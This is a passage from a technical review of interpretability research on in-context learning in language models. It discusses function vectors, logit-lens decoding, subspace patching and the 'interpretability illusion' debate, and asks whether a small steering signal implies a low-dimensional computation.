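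### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares whether a vector makes a model perform a task with whether the answer can be read from the model's intermediate states. It covers the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The 12 tasks are antonyms, synonyms, categories, capitals, English-to-Spanish translation, colours of objects, past tenses, plurals, capitalisation, first letters, reversed words and reversed sentiment.

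Nadaf wrote eight prompt templates for each task, such as "The capital of {X} is". The function vector is a difference between whole states at the last position instead of a sum of head outputs:

v = average state after five examples and a query − average state after the query alone

Each average covers 15 inputs. Nadaf then added v to prompts without examples, trying a range of layers and strengths and keeping the best result. Nadaf read the answers with the logit lens and counted a prompt as correct if the correct answer's first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

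Nadaf expected to find cases where the lens could read the answer but the vector failed to steer the model. With a threshold of 10% for both measures, only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model fit this pattern. Both methods succeeded in 58 combinations and failed in one. In the other 10, steering worked but the lens couldn't read the answer.

The table shows three of those 10 cases, followed by two translation results for comparison. The last two columns come from a small neural network that Nadaf trained to predict the answers from the states, and from a control network trained on shuffled answers.

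| Model and task | Steering, average over templates | Steering, best template | Logit lens | Trained network | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capitals | 66.5% | 88% | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% |
| Llama instruct, first letters | 77.7% | 96% | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemma instruct, first letters | 74.8% | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% |
| Llama base, English to Spanish | 83.3% | 94% | 42.0% | 22.9% | 11.1% |
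| Mistral base, English to Spanish | 81.8% | 92% | 100% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

Translation passed the lens's 10% threshold in all six models, so it isn't an example of steering working without a readable answer. The Mistral result also contradicts Nadaf's statement that steering matches or beats the lens for every task and model.

Nadaf repeated the test with a tuned lens to check whether the logit lens was the wrong tool for intermediate layers. Under a slightly different count, there were 14 cases of steering without a readable answer. The tuned lens removed only one of them, first letters in Llama instruct, where the score rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. The score for capitals in Llama base stayed at 5.6%. But this tuned lens can only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it would miss an answer written along different directions. Nadaf calls this restriction conservative, but failing to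 find the answer is less informative with a weaker decoder.

The trained network found the answer in 5 of the original 10 cases. Three of the other five involve colours, where the control scored higher than the real network because a few common colours are easy to guess. The network reached only 7.6% on Spanish in Mistral, where the logit lens reached 100%. Its failures are therefore poor evidence that an answer is missing.

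A larger problem is that the main comparison uses states from *unsteered* runs. Without the vector, Llama base named the capital only 8% of the time, so the lens could be expected to find few correct answers. When Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs, the score for capitals still never exceeded 7.8%. But at the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction, which should be right far more often if steering works 88% of the time. The scores probably differ because steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens or so, while the lens score counts only the first. The model may write something else before it names the capital.

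In Mistral instruct, the answers became readable after steering, with the lens score for colours rising from 1.2% to 91.8%. This fits the idea that the vector starts a computation that later produces the answer. The best layers for steering were also much earlier than those where the lens worked. In Llama instruct, the best layer for the past-tense vector was about 14 on average, while the lens score first passed 10% at layer 24.

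The vectors also don't look like answers. When Nadaf decoded them with the unembedding, on average no more than 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct outputs for the task in any model, even though some of the vectors steered with over 90% accuracy. This result is less meaningful for vectors from early layers, because models don't normally apply the unembedding there.

The vectors transferred well between templates. In Llama base, accuracy on capitals was 63.2% when the vector came from a different template and 66.5% when it came from the same one. But every template names its task, even without examples, so subtracting one average from the other may remove much of the rule and leave a more general signal, such as "give the answer now". Adding the capitals vector to a prompt that asks for something else could test this.

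### Changing the query

The best way to separate a rule from an answer is to use a different query in each run, as Dumas and colleagues did. Suppose the source prompt has French examples and asks for *cat*, while the receiving prompt has Spanish examples and asks for *dog*. The output then shows what the patch moved:

| Output | What the patch moved |
|---|---|
| *chien* (French for "dog") | The rule |
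| *chat* (French for "cat") | The answer |
| *gato* (Spanish for "cat") | The word's meaning, without the language |
| *perro* (Spanish for "dog") | Nothing that affected the output |

Only the output *chien* shows that the model applied the inserted rule to its own query. *Perro* would be hard to interpret at a late layer, because the patch might contain the rule but too few layers might remain to apply it. The experiment therefore has to patch middle layers too.

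Several of the studies already discussed use some version of this design:

| Study | What they moved | Does the source use other queries? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | A subspace of about 70 or 92 dimensions | No | Can't separate rule from answer |
| Xu and colleagues | A subspace of about 1,180 dimensions | In some tests | The rule stays the same when the query changes |
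| Hendel and colleagues | The whole state | Yes | Doesn't show which part holds the rule |
| Todd and colleagues | One vector per task | Yes | Doesn't show that tasks share a small subspace |
| Nadaf | One vector per task and template | Yes | The receiving prompt names the task |
| Dumas and colleagues | The whole state | Yes | The prompts name the languages |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Average outputs of selected heads | Yes | Doesn't measure the number of dimensions |
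| Hu and colleagues | Six directions in each of three heads | Yes | Covers only addition |

Hendel et al. and Todd et al. therefore provide good evidence that a state can carry a rule inferred from examples to a new query. Hu et al. come closest to showing that a small subspace can do this.

In word tasks on Llama 2 7B, patches by Dumas and colleagues moved the finished answer from layer 17 onwards. If Llama-3-8B behaves similarly, patching the concept subspace at layer 30 from a run that asked for *cat* would more likely produce *chat* than *chien*.

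## When a successful patch misleads

A patch can make a model follow a new rule even though the model never uses the patched subspace for that purpose. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen, and later work found that some training methods tend to produce patches that do more than the model does on its own.

### A path the model does not use

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

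h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input, and the signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ also copies the input, but its value doesn't affect the output, so it is causally disconnected. h₂ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but has the same value (here zero) for every input.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The two states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by (4, 0, 4). The projection of this difference onto v is (2, 2, 0), so the patched state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

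| Patched part | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along the mixture has the same effect on the output as patching h₃, although patching h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect. The unit h₁ differs between the two runs, and h₂ can influence the output. The patch uses the difference in h₁ to change h₂ in a way that no ordinary input does. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. It can also occur in larger subspaces, because adding directions that hardly vary between the runs doesn't change the patch's effect. Patching a 70-dimensional subspace could therefore succeed because of a single such mixture.

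### Learning a subspace from the effect of a patch

Few researchers would pick this mixture by hand, but an optimiser might find it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a widely used method that learns a subspace by training on the effect of the patch. The researcher chooses a variable that the model might represent, such as the output language, and collects pairs of prompts. For each pair, they work out how the model should answer one prompt if only this variable took its value from the other.

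DAS then rotates the state so that its first few coordinates form a candidate subspace, copies those coordinates from one run into the other, and lets the model finish. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, with the model's own weights fixed, to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −average of log P(expected answer after the patch)

The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the patched model gives the expected output. In the three-unit network, both h₃ and the mixture produce the expected output, so this training objective does not favor h₃ over the mixture.

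### Two directions for the order of names

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". The correct next word is *Anna*, the name that occurs only once. Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name.

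They used DAS to train two directions to carry the signal, one in the hidden units of layer 8's feed-forward network and one in the residual stream after layer 8. The earlier research had found that this feed-forward network contributes little to the task. They measured how much each patch reduced the log odds of *Anna* over *Tom*. A reduction of 100% makes the two names equally likely on average, and a larger one makes *Tom* more likely.

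| Patched part | Reduction in log odds | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, all hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward network, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

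Patching one learned direction in the feed-forward network had a substantial effect, while copying all the hidden units slightly strengthened the correct answer. The network has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space can't affect anything later. Removing the learned direction's component in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect.

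Makelov and colleagues also tested a feed-forward network with random weights. They trained a direction in its hidden units and added the resulting change in its output to the real network's output. The effect was even larger than before, so it seems to depend more on the layer's position, between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, than on anything the layer has learned. The researchers expect such directions to exist in most feed-forward layers in that position. A 100-dimensional subspace gave a similar result, with a reduction of 62%.

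They consider the residual-stream direction sound. Every part of the residual stream after layer 8 is connected to some later component, so they tested the part of the direction that the three main name-copying heads don't read. Removing it weakened the patch only slightly. The learned direction was also close to the one that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names (cosine similarity 0.78), and the heads in layers 7 and 8 write along it.

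They also give a structural reason why patches in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. Everything that earlier layers have computed at a position passes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass a patch there. A signal can bypass a patch in a feed-forward network because the network is a side branch. They recommend running methods such as DAS in the residual stream and using more than the final output to check the results.

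### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They show that h₃, the direction that is supposed to be sound, can fail the test of removing the disconnected part.

The output of the three-unit network depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so every direction at right angles to (0, 2, 1) is disconnected. The direction of h₃ has a part of this kind:

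(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first vector on the right has no effect on the output, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. When Wu and colleagues patch with only the second vector, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so most of the effect disappears.

Their figure depends on leaving the second vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along its direction, which means rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example the rescaled patch gives exactly 5, so h₃ passes. The mixture of h₁ and h₂ then passes too, because its connected part lies along the same direction, (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the mixture gives 2.6 and fails, as h₃ does. The test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's wider point.

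The states of the three-unit network vary only along (1, 0, 1), and this line can have a component along directions that the output ignores. Real activations will usually also contain variation that later layers ignore, so a good representation can have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues therefore regard these effects as discoveries about distributed representations, and think a well-supported case would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

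Makelov and colleagues themselves show that rotating the hidden units can make the mixture the unit that carries the signal. Calling the mixture illusory therefore assumes that the original units are meaningful parts. They reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to combine the feed-forward network's activations with the residual stream. They think this would give a less principled explanation, because different components do different work.

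Wu and colleagues also dispute the experimental evidence. The feed-forward direction switched only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that log odds can fall by a large percentage when nothing important has changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds fall by about half.

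But GPT-2's preference is much stronger than in that example. Its average log odds are about 3.5, or 33 to 1, and cutting the log odds by 46.7% would still leave odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to such a signal, so a single one can matter without switching the answer.

The criticism is more damaging to a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall. They trained a direction on a single pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and evaluated it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the other prompt's answer, and it may not work for any other fact. The experiment on names avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names and a new template.

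The two groups agree on where GPT-2 represents the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, interchange accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward network. The −8% from copying all the hidden units is the most useful number in the dispute because it measures what the whole layer passes on when the order of the names changes, without requiring anyone to decide which part of a direction is legitimate.

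### When a part does more than the whole

Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound also had a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). This looks odd because the whole state includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain such results in *Whose Effect Is It?*.

Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states, and let w record how strongly each coordinate affects the log odds of the new answer over the old one. To first order, which means treating the later layers as linear over the range of the patch:

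effect of the whole state = w · Δ

effect of a direction d of length 1 = (w · d)(d · Δ)

The separate effects of copying each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of copying the whole state. If Δ = (3, 2) and w = (1, −1), copying the first coordinate changes the log odds by 3, copying the second changes them by −2, and copying both changes them by 1. The first coordinate has three times the total effect only because the second coordinate's effect has the opposite sign. This larger effect doesn't show that the first coordinate represents the variable more cleanly than the whole state does.

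Minimising cross-entropy favours such parts, because the loss keeps falling as the expected answer becomes more probable, even after the patch has matched the model's normal behaviour. To first order, for a single pair of prompts, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w. In the three-unit network, patching along this direction from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives an output of about 9.3, while patching the whole state gives 5.

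The same formula covers the dormant pathway. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), the change between the runs does not affect the output, so copying the whole state does nothing. Copying only along the direction halfway between Δ and w still has an effect of 0.5. This can happen anywhere in a network, including the residual stream.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the role of the training objective on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first used DAS to train single directions at the last position after the final layer, where copying the whole state from another run reproduces that run's output exactly. Directions trained with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect of copying the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect.

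The researchers then changed only the training objective, penalising the squared distance from the total effect instead. With the same starting directions, the results were a median of 3.0% away from the total effect. This is strong evidence that most of the excess came from the original objective. Testing on new prompts did not generally remove the excess, because a learned direction can exaggerate an effect just as consistently on prompts it was not trained on.

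Copying the whole state at one position within the network usually produces only part of the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching in six smaller models, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one film-review task, patching the whole state at the word *cherished* in layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while patching only the direction DAS learned produced 86%.

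DAS also changed the output at 4,300 places where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, though usually only slightly. Using the total effect as the target for the squared error did not help inside the network, because most places don't normally produce an effect that large. When the target was the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, the learned effects ended up close to that value.

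Much of the excess inside the network depends on attention. A learned patch can make later heads attend more to the patched position than a whole-state patch would. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention patterns to those from the unpatched run, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its summed effect.

One proposed reporting check for any learned patch compares its effect with that of patching the whole state at the same place. Researchers should measure the whole-state effect both alone and together with one other region of the sentence, since some places matter only in combination. They should then report the learned effect as a multiple of the larger whole-state effect and attribute any excess to the direction that training selected. If whole-state patching has no effect, a successful learned patch is not evidence that the model uses that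 place. The proposal also includes repeating the patch with attention patterns fixed.

The check compares effect sizes, so it can't establish that a direction is the right one. The mixture of h₁ and h₂ would pass because its effect equals that of the whole state. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 would have a larger effect than the whole state, even though evidence from the heads that write and read it supports it.

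### States the model never produces

Patches can also create states that no prompt produces. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common methods, including DAS, move states away from their natural distribution.

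This is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference. But Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes switches the decision by activating a unit that no natural input activates. In a version that adds a context signal, the same patch gives the intended answer in some contexts and an unrelated one in others, so testing in only one context could miss the problem.

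Adding a penalty to DAS reduces the risk by pulling each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy, though hidden pathways may still remain.

### Checking the in-context learning studies

The two main studies of in-context learning, by Tang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, found their subspaces using covariance and agreement between layers, respectively. Neither method selects directions by how much they change the output. DAS does, and this inflates its effects. Hu and colleagues are a partial exception, because they chose their attention heads by optimising the effect of an injected vector. But they also found, without injection, that erasing the added number from three heads halved accuracy on ordinary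 prompts.

Both concept-subspace studies patched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, but this is less reassuring near the output, where Tang and colleagues worked. In the two-answer tasks that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied, the average change in the final state was at a median angle of 79.7° to the direction that affects which answer is chosen. Their formula implies that, at that angle, patching a single direction could have about 3.3 times the total effect. The matched-rank controls on CounterFact show that the choice of directions matters, but they don't rule out this problem, because a random subspace is unlikely to contain such a direction.

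The concept subspace never did better than the whole state in the comparisons that Tang and colleagues report, whether on facts or on output languages. These results contain no sign of an excess, but accuracy and override success only record which answer comes first. Suppose the correct answer has log odds of −1 against its main rival in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, so the total effect is 3. A subspace with three times this effect and a complement with minus twice this effect would give:

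| Patch | Change in log odds | Log odds after the patch | Correct answer first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | No |
| Whole state | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Subspace | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| Complement | −6 | −7 | No |

If we measured only accuracy, the subspace would appear to match the whole state and the complement would appear to do nothing. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that accuracy could not distinguish the learned direction from the whole state in 317 of the 1,103 cases with an excess at the final layer, because both got every test pair right.

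Accuracy was far from perfect in the experiments on facts, so a large excess of signal for the relation could have produced some extra correct answers. No such gain appeared, which is mild evidence against a large excess. The evidence is weak because many of the remaining errors may involve facts that the model doesn't know, and a stronger signal would not correct those.

On facts in Qwen2.5-7B, patching the complement made accuracy worse than no patch. We would expect this if the subspace had an inflated effect, because the complement would then push the answer back. But an unnatural combination of two states could also explain the drop, and accuracies don't add up the way first-order effects do. Reporting the change in log odds for the subspace, the complement and the whole state on the same prompts would show whether the subspace's effect is inflated.

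Xu and colleagues measured log probabilities, which don't have this threshold, and their patches never exceeded the total effect. At a middle layer, however, the right comparison is with how much patching the whole state recovers at that layer, which may be less than the total effect.

Some of the other interventions probably take models further from their natural states. For example, Hu and colleagues amplified one head sixfold, and Xu and colleagues set most of a state's dimensions to zero in their isolation test. These results show what the later layers can do with a signal, but they are weaker evidence of how those layers normally receive it.

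## Whether a compact mediator implies a low-dimensional computation

Suppose better experiments confirm the most favourable reading of the patching results, so that a few dozen directions carry the inferred rule and the model needs them. It still wouldn't follow that the model works out its answers in a few dozen dimensions. Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

- the dimension of the signal that selects a rule, such as "answer in French"
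- the dimension of the activations while the model applies that rule to different queries
- the complexity of the map from query to answer, which for a linear map can mean its rank, the number of dimensions its outputs can fill.

Subspace patching measures the size of the signal. An argument from a small signal to a small computation would have to run like this:

1. A small subspace carries the signal that selects the rule.
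2. The later layers get everything they need from that subspace.
3. So they work in only a few dimensions when they apply the rule.
4. Working in a few dimensions, they can carry out only a simple map from queries to answers.

The patching studies give evidence only for the first step. The second step is doubtful even in simple cases, because the later layers also depend on the query, and information about it can reach them outside the subspace. Patching tends to hide this because it changes only what differs between two runs. If the query is *dog* in both runs, any information that depends only on *dog* is the same in both. Patching the complement of the subspace may then restore none of the model's performance, even though the model couldn't answer without the information there.

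### Two maps and a switch

A small example shows that the argument is invalid. Let a model's state consist of one number z and a query x made of 1,000 numbers, and let its output be

y = zAx + (1 − z)Bx

where A and B are different 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of full rank, so the outputs of each fill all 1,000 dimensions. The model applies A when z = 1 and B when z = 0. In a two-dimensional version, A might swap the two numbers in the query and B might reverse the sign of the second. The query (3, 5) then gives (5, 3) when z = 1 and (3, −5) when z = 0.

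Copying z from a run with the other rule always switches the rule, even if that run had a different query. Copying the other 1,000 numbers between runs with the same query does nothing. A random direction contains on average only 0.1% of the squared length of the change in z, so patching along one, as a matched-rank control, doesn't switch the rule either. Setting z to its other value in a clean run removes the original rule, which shows that z is necessary. This one-dimensional mediator passes every test, yet the map from query to answer has rank 1,000 under either rule.

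An ordinary feed-forward layer can implement such a switch. Take a hidden unit that computes

max(0, a · x − K(1 − z))

where a is one row of A and K is larger than a · x ever gets. When z = 1, the unit passes on any positive value of a · x, and when z = 0 it is silent. A second unit can handle the negative values, and two more can do the same for B. Four thousand units are enough for all 1,000 outputs, and a single direction in the state controls them all.

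Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to function references in programming, which let one part of a program call a function defined elsewhere. We can't infer the length of a function's code from the length of its name.

### Why the regression model hides the difference

In Tang and colleagues' regression model, the calculation is as low-dimensional as the rule. The output is y = β · Uᵀx. If r = 10, a learner that knows U reduces the query x to the ten numbers in Uᵀx, multiplies each by the corresponding number in β and adds the results.

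But the two sizes match because the output is a single number. Each rule is then a list of weights that reads the query along one direction, so rules that span ten dimensions can read the query along only ten. A language model's layers produce states with thousands of numbers. If the output is a vector, the natural extension of the model is

y = (β₁W₁ + β₂W₂ + … + βᵣWᵣ)x

Here r numbers still select the rule, but each W can be a full-rank matrix that uses the whole query. The switch is the case with two matrices and β = (z, 1 − z). A learner that already knows the matrices has only r numbers to estimate, so it may need very few examples. Fast learning is therefore not evidence that the computation is low-dimensional.

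### A small choice and a large vocabulary

One number is enough to choose between French and Spanish, but translating also requires a vocabulary. Choosing between the two languages takes one bit. Picking one French word out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so a table of arbitrary pairs for 10,000 English words would take about 133,000 bits. The real table is more compressible because some pairs are related, such as *soldier* and *soldat*, but others, such as *dog* and *chien*, have no resemblance to exploit.

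| Quantity | Two-matrix example | French or Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Signal that selects the rule | 1 dimension | 1 dimension would be enough |
| Activations while the model applies the rule | 1,000 dimensions | Not known |
| Map from query to answer | Rank 1,000 | Roughly one entry per word |

The patches by Dumas and colleagues that produced *limone* fit this division, because the copied state supplied the language and the receiving prompt supplied the meaning.

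But a large vocabulary does not prove that the activations need many dimensions. If 10,000 words had unembedding vectors evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a state pointing at one of them would give that word the highest score, so two dimensions would be enough to select any word. The fourth step of the argument fails for the same reason, since a complicated table can fit into very few dimensions. On the circle, though, the right word would beat its neighbours by only about 0.0000002, so very slight noise could change the answer. Real models probably spread their words over many more dimensions for this reason, but only evidence about the later layers can settle whether they do.

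### What the later layers do

Function vectors stop working when researchers add them too late, which suggests that the later layers do substantial computation. Todd and colleagues argue that if a vector only shifted each word's representation by a fixed amount, the residual stream would carry that shift to the output equally well from any layer. The largest models show both the strongest effects and the sharpest drop in late layers. Todd and colleagues contrast this pattern with earlier findings about word arithmetic inside transformers, where the added vectors work best in late layers and have little or no effect in early ones.

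They infer that the later layers transform the vector nonlinearly. That is reasonable, but the computation could still be low-dimensional, because a nonlinear step can act on just two numbers.

Xu and colleagues provide a more direct measure by counting the directions that account for 95% of the variation between queries. This count rises sharply in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 70B. They suggest that the model integrates information from the prompt into a higher-dimensional subspace for later computation. Because the rule is the same for every query, these dimensions reflect how the model applies the rule, not the signal that selects it. If applying a rule meant compressing the query into a few dimensions, we would expect the count to fall at some point after the examples have had their effect, not to rise as the model starts to use them.

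The count is an imperfect measure because it depends on how much the states vary in each direction relative to the others. Suppose states vary in ten directions, with a variance of 171 along one and 1 along each of the others. The largest direction accounts for 95% of the total, so the count is one. If its variance falls to 1, the count rises to ten, although the other nine variances haven't changed. Some of the variation may also have no effect on the model's output. Still, Xu and colleagues' patches worked better with larger subspaces, which suggests that many of the directions matter.

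In other tasks, dimension falls as the model learns from examples. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, built two-label tasks from the models' own states. They chose a direction at some layer and labelled each sentence by whether its state had a positive or negative component along that direction, which made it hard for a model to guess the rule from familiar categories. They showed eight models a series of labelled sentences and asked for the next label.

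Models learned the rule well when sentences varied strongly along the chosen direction. In those cases, the final-layer states for each label formed tighter, lower-dimensional clusters as the number of examples grew. When sentences varied little along the direction, accuracy stayed low and the clusters barely changed. Across models, directions, layers and numbers of examples, the correlation between cluster dimension and accuracy was −0.87.

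This is compatible with the result for Llama-3.1 70B. Xu and colleagues counted dimensions from layer to layer while a model named many different objects, whereas Xiong and colleagues measured the spread within each of two classes at the last layer. A model that only has to choose a label can discard most of its information about the sentence by the last layer, but a model that has to name an object must keep *raisin* distinct from *crepe*. In Xiong and colleagues' tasks, a single direction defines the rule, yet the clusters spread over dozens of dimensions. So the dimension of the signal is a poor guide to the dimension of the activations, even in a task where the activations become more compact.

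### When a fixed vector is too late

The same split between signal and computation appears when researchers try to replace the examples with a vector at the very end of the network. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measured how 30 examples change the last-position state in the final layer. For 256 unlabelled queries, they computed the difference between the state with examples and the state h without them, and then fitted three ways of predicting it:

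fixed vector: v = c

linear map: v = Wh

small network: v = W₂ max(0, W₁h)

The fixed vector c is the average difference, so it is the same for every query. The other two depend on the query through h. The researchers added the predicted v to the final-layer state for new queries, with no examples in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on eight classification datasets.

| Method | Accuracy |
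|---|---|
| No examples, no vector | 63.5% |
| Fixed vector | 55.7% |
| Linear map of the query's state | 75.2% |
| Small network | 77.7% |
| 30 examples | 82.7% |

The fixed vector did worse than no vector, while the linear map recovered much of the benefit of the examples. A fixed vector can do little here because only the unembedding comes after it, so it adds the same amount to the score for *positive* whatever the review. Suppose *positive* outscores the other label by 1 for a good review and by 2 for a bad one. To get both right, a constant would have to keep the first margin above zero while bringing the second below zero, which is impossible because the second margin is larger.

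Fixed vectors are more useful earlier in the network. In the same comparison, Hendel and colleagues' method, which inserts its vector at an intermediate layer, reached 70.8%. The later layers can combine such a vector with the query, which the unembedding can't do.

A query-dependent map need not be high-dimensional. The datasets have between 2 and 14 labels, and only the differences between the labels' scores affect the answer. W can therefore affect the choice of label along at most 13 dimensions, or one for a two-label task, however many entries it has. Kwon, Choi and Sohn show that applying the rule requires a calculation on the query, but we can't determine from their tasks whether that calculation is high-dimensional in general.

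### Does one vector limit the map?

There is a theoretical argument that one vector does limit what the model can compute. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that an injected task vector acts as a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. The analysis concerns transformers made only of attention layers, without the usual softmax, that learn to predict y = Wx from examples, where W is a matrix. With weights b₁ to bₙ, the vector contains an input part and an output part:

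x̄ = b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

ȳ = b₁y₁ + … + bₙyₙ

When the prompt has no other examples, the model has to estimate W from this one pair. Up to a scaling factor, its estimate is

Ŵ = ȳx̄ᵀ

For a new query x, the prediction is ȳ multiplied by the number x̄ · x. Every prediction is therefore a multiple of ȳ, so the map has rank one.

The researchers use this to predict which tasks a task vector can't do. Their proposition states that a rank-one matrix W can map two nonzero vectors x and y to each other, so that Wx = y and Wy = x, only if y = x or y = −x. All outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line, and x and y are both outputs of W, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives x = cy = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1.

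They then tested two-way tasks, which mix a mapping with its inverse. A prompt might contain "a → A", "B → b" and "c → C", and end with "D →". The table shows some results for Llama-7B with ten examples. Each cell gives accuracy with the examples, then with the task vector.

| Task | Forward | Reverse | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100%, 91% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 55% |
| English to French | 83%, 84% | 82%, 70% | 54%, 35% |
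| Present tense to gerund | 99%, 95% | 100%, 97% | 80%, 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88%, 78% | 94%, 89% | 76%, 51% |
| Copying letters | | | 100%, 98% |
| Antonyms | | | 83%, 73% |

The letters give the clearest result. The model makes no errors with examples, but with the vector it gets just over half right, usually choosing the correct letter but often in the wrong case. Translation is harder to interpret because the model does poorly on the two-way task even with examples. The researchers explain the good results for copying and antonyms as the two exceptions their proposition allows, y = x and y = −x.

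Although the vector fails on two-way tasks, the map that Llama applies after receiving it can't have rank one. If it did, all its predictions would lie on one line, so a single vector could not turn *a* into *A* and *b* into *B*, let alone handle 91% of the alphabet, as it does. The exception for copying doesn't explain this result, because a rank-one matrix can copy one vector, but copying 26 letters with linearly independent vectors takes a rank of 26. The exception for antonyms requires *hot* and *cold* to have exactly opposite vectors, which is unlikely, since models tend to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts.

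The failure may have a simpler cause. The prompt that supplies the vector also ends with a query. If that query is an upper-case letter, the vector may encode "write it in lower case" instead of "switch the case", which would be right for about half of the new queries. On this account, the vector selects one of two procedures based on the original query, when the choice should depend on the new one. One could test this by checking whether the errors change when the original query is in lower case.

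Other results fit the idea that the vector is a weighted sum of examples. In Llama, just before the layer where injection works best, the last arrow draws on the answers of all the examples. Disturbing one example at a time changed the vector by amounts that closely followed the weights the theory predicts. These results concern how the model forms the vector, but they don't establish a limit on what later layers can do with it.

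The researchers also tried to overcome the limit by replacing the state at every arrow in a few-shot prompt with a separate task vector. With one example in the prompt, this raised Llama-13B's accuracy on two-way tasks from 60.4% with a single vector to 61.8%. With four examples, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.5%. Gains of one or two points weakly support the view that rank was the main obstacle.

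The theory also leaves out feed-forward layers, which could let a transformer avoid the limit. In the switch example, they let one direction choose between two full-rank maps. The theorems restrict the form of the attention weights, assume normally distributed inputs, and identify settings where the gradient of the training loss can vanish. They don't prove that training reaches those settings, although the researchers' small trained models had the predicted structure. The researchers say their conjecture may not completely describe in-context learning.

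### Tasks where the calculation may be small

The stronger reading is most plausible for arithmetic. In Hu and colleagues' study of adding a constant k, the signal is a quantity that the calculation needs, unlike the arbitrary switch z. Their waves with period 10 place the last digit of k on a circle, where adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles. For 25 + 7, 25 is at 180° and 7 is at 252°. The angles add up to 432°, or 72° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 32.

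A model can add angles with very few numbers:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

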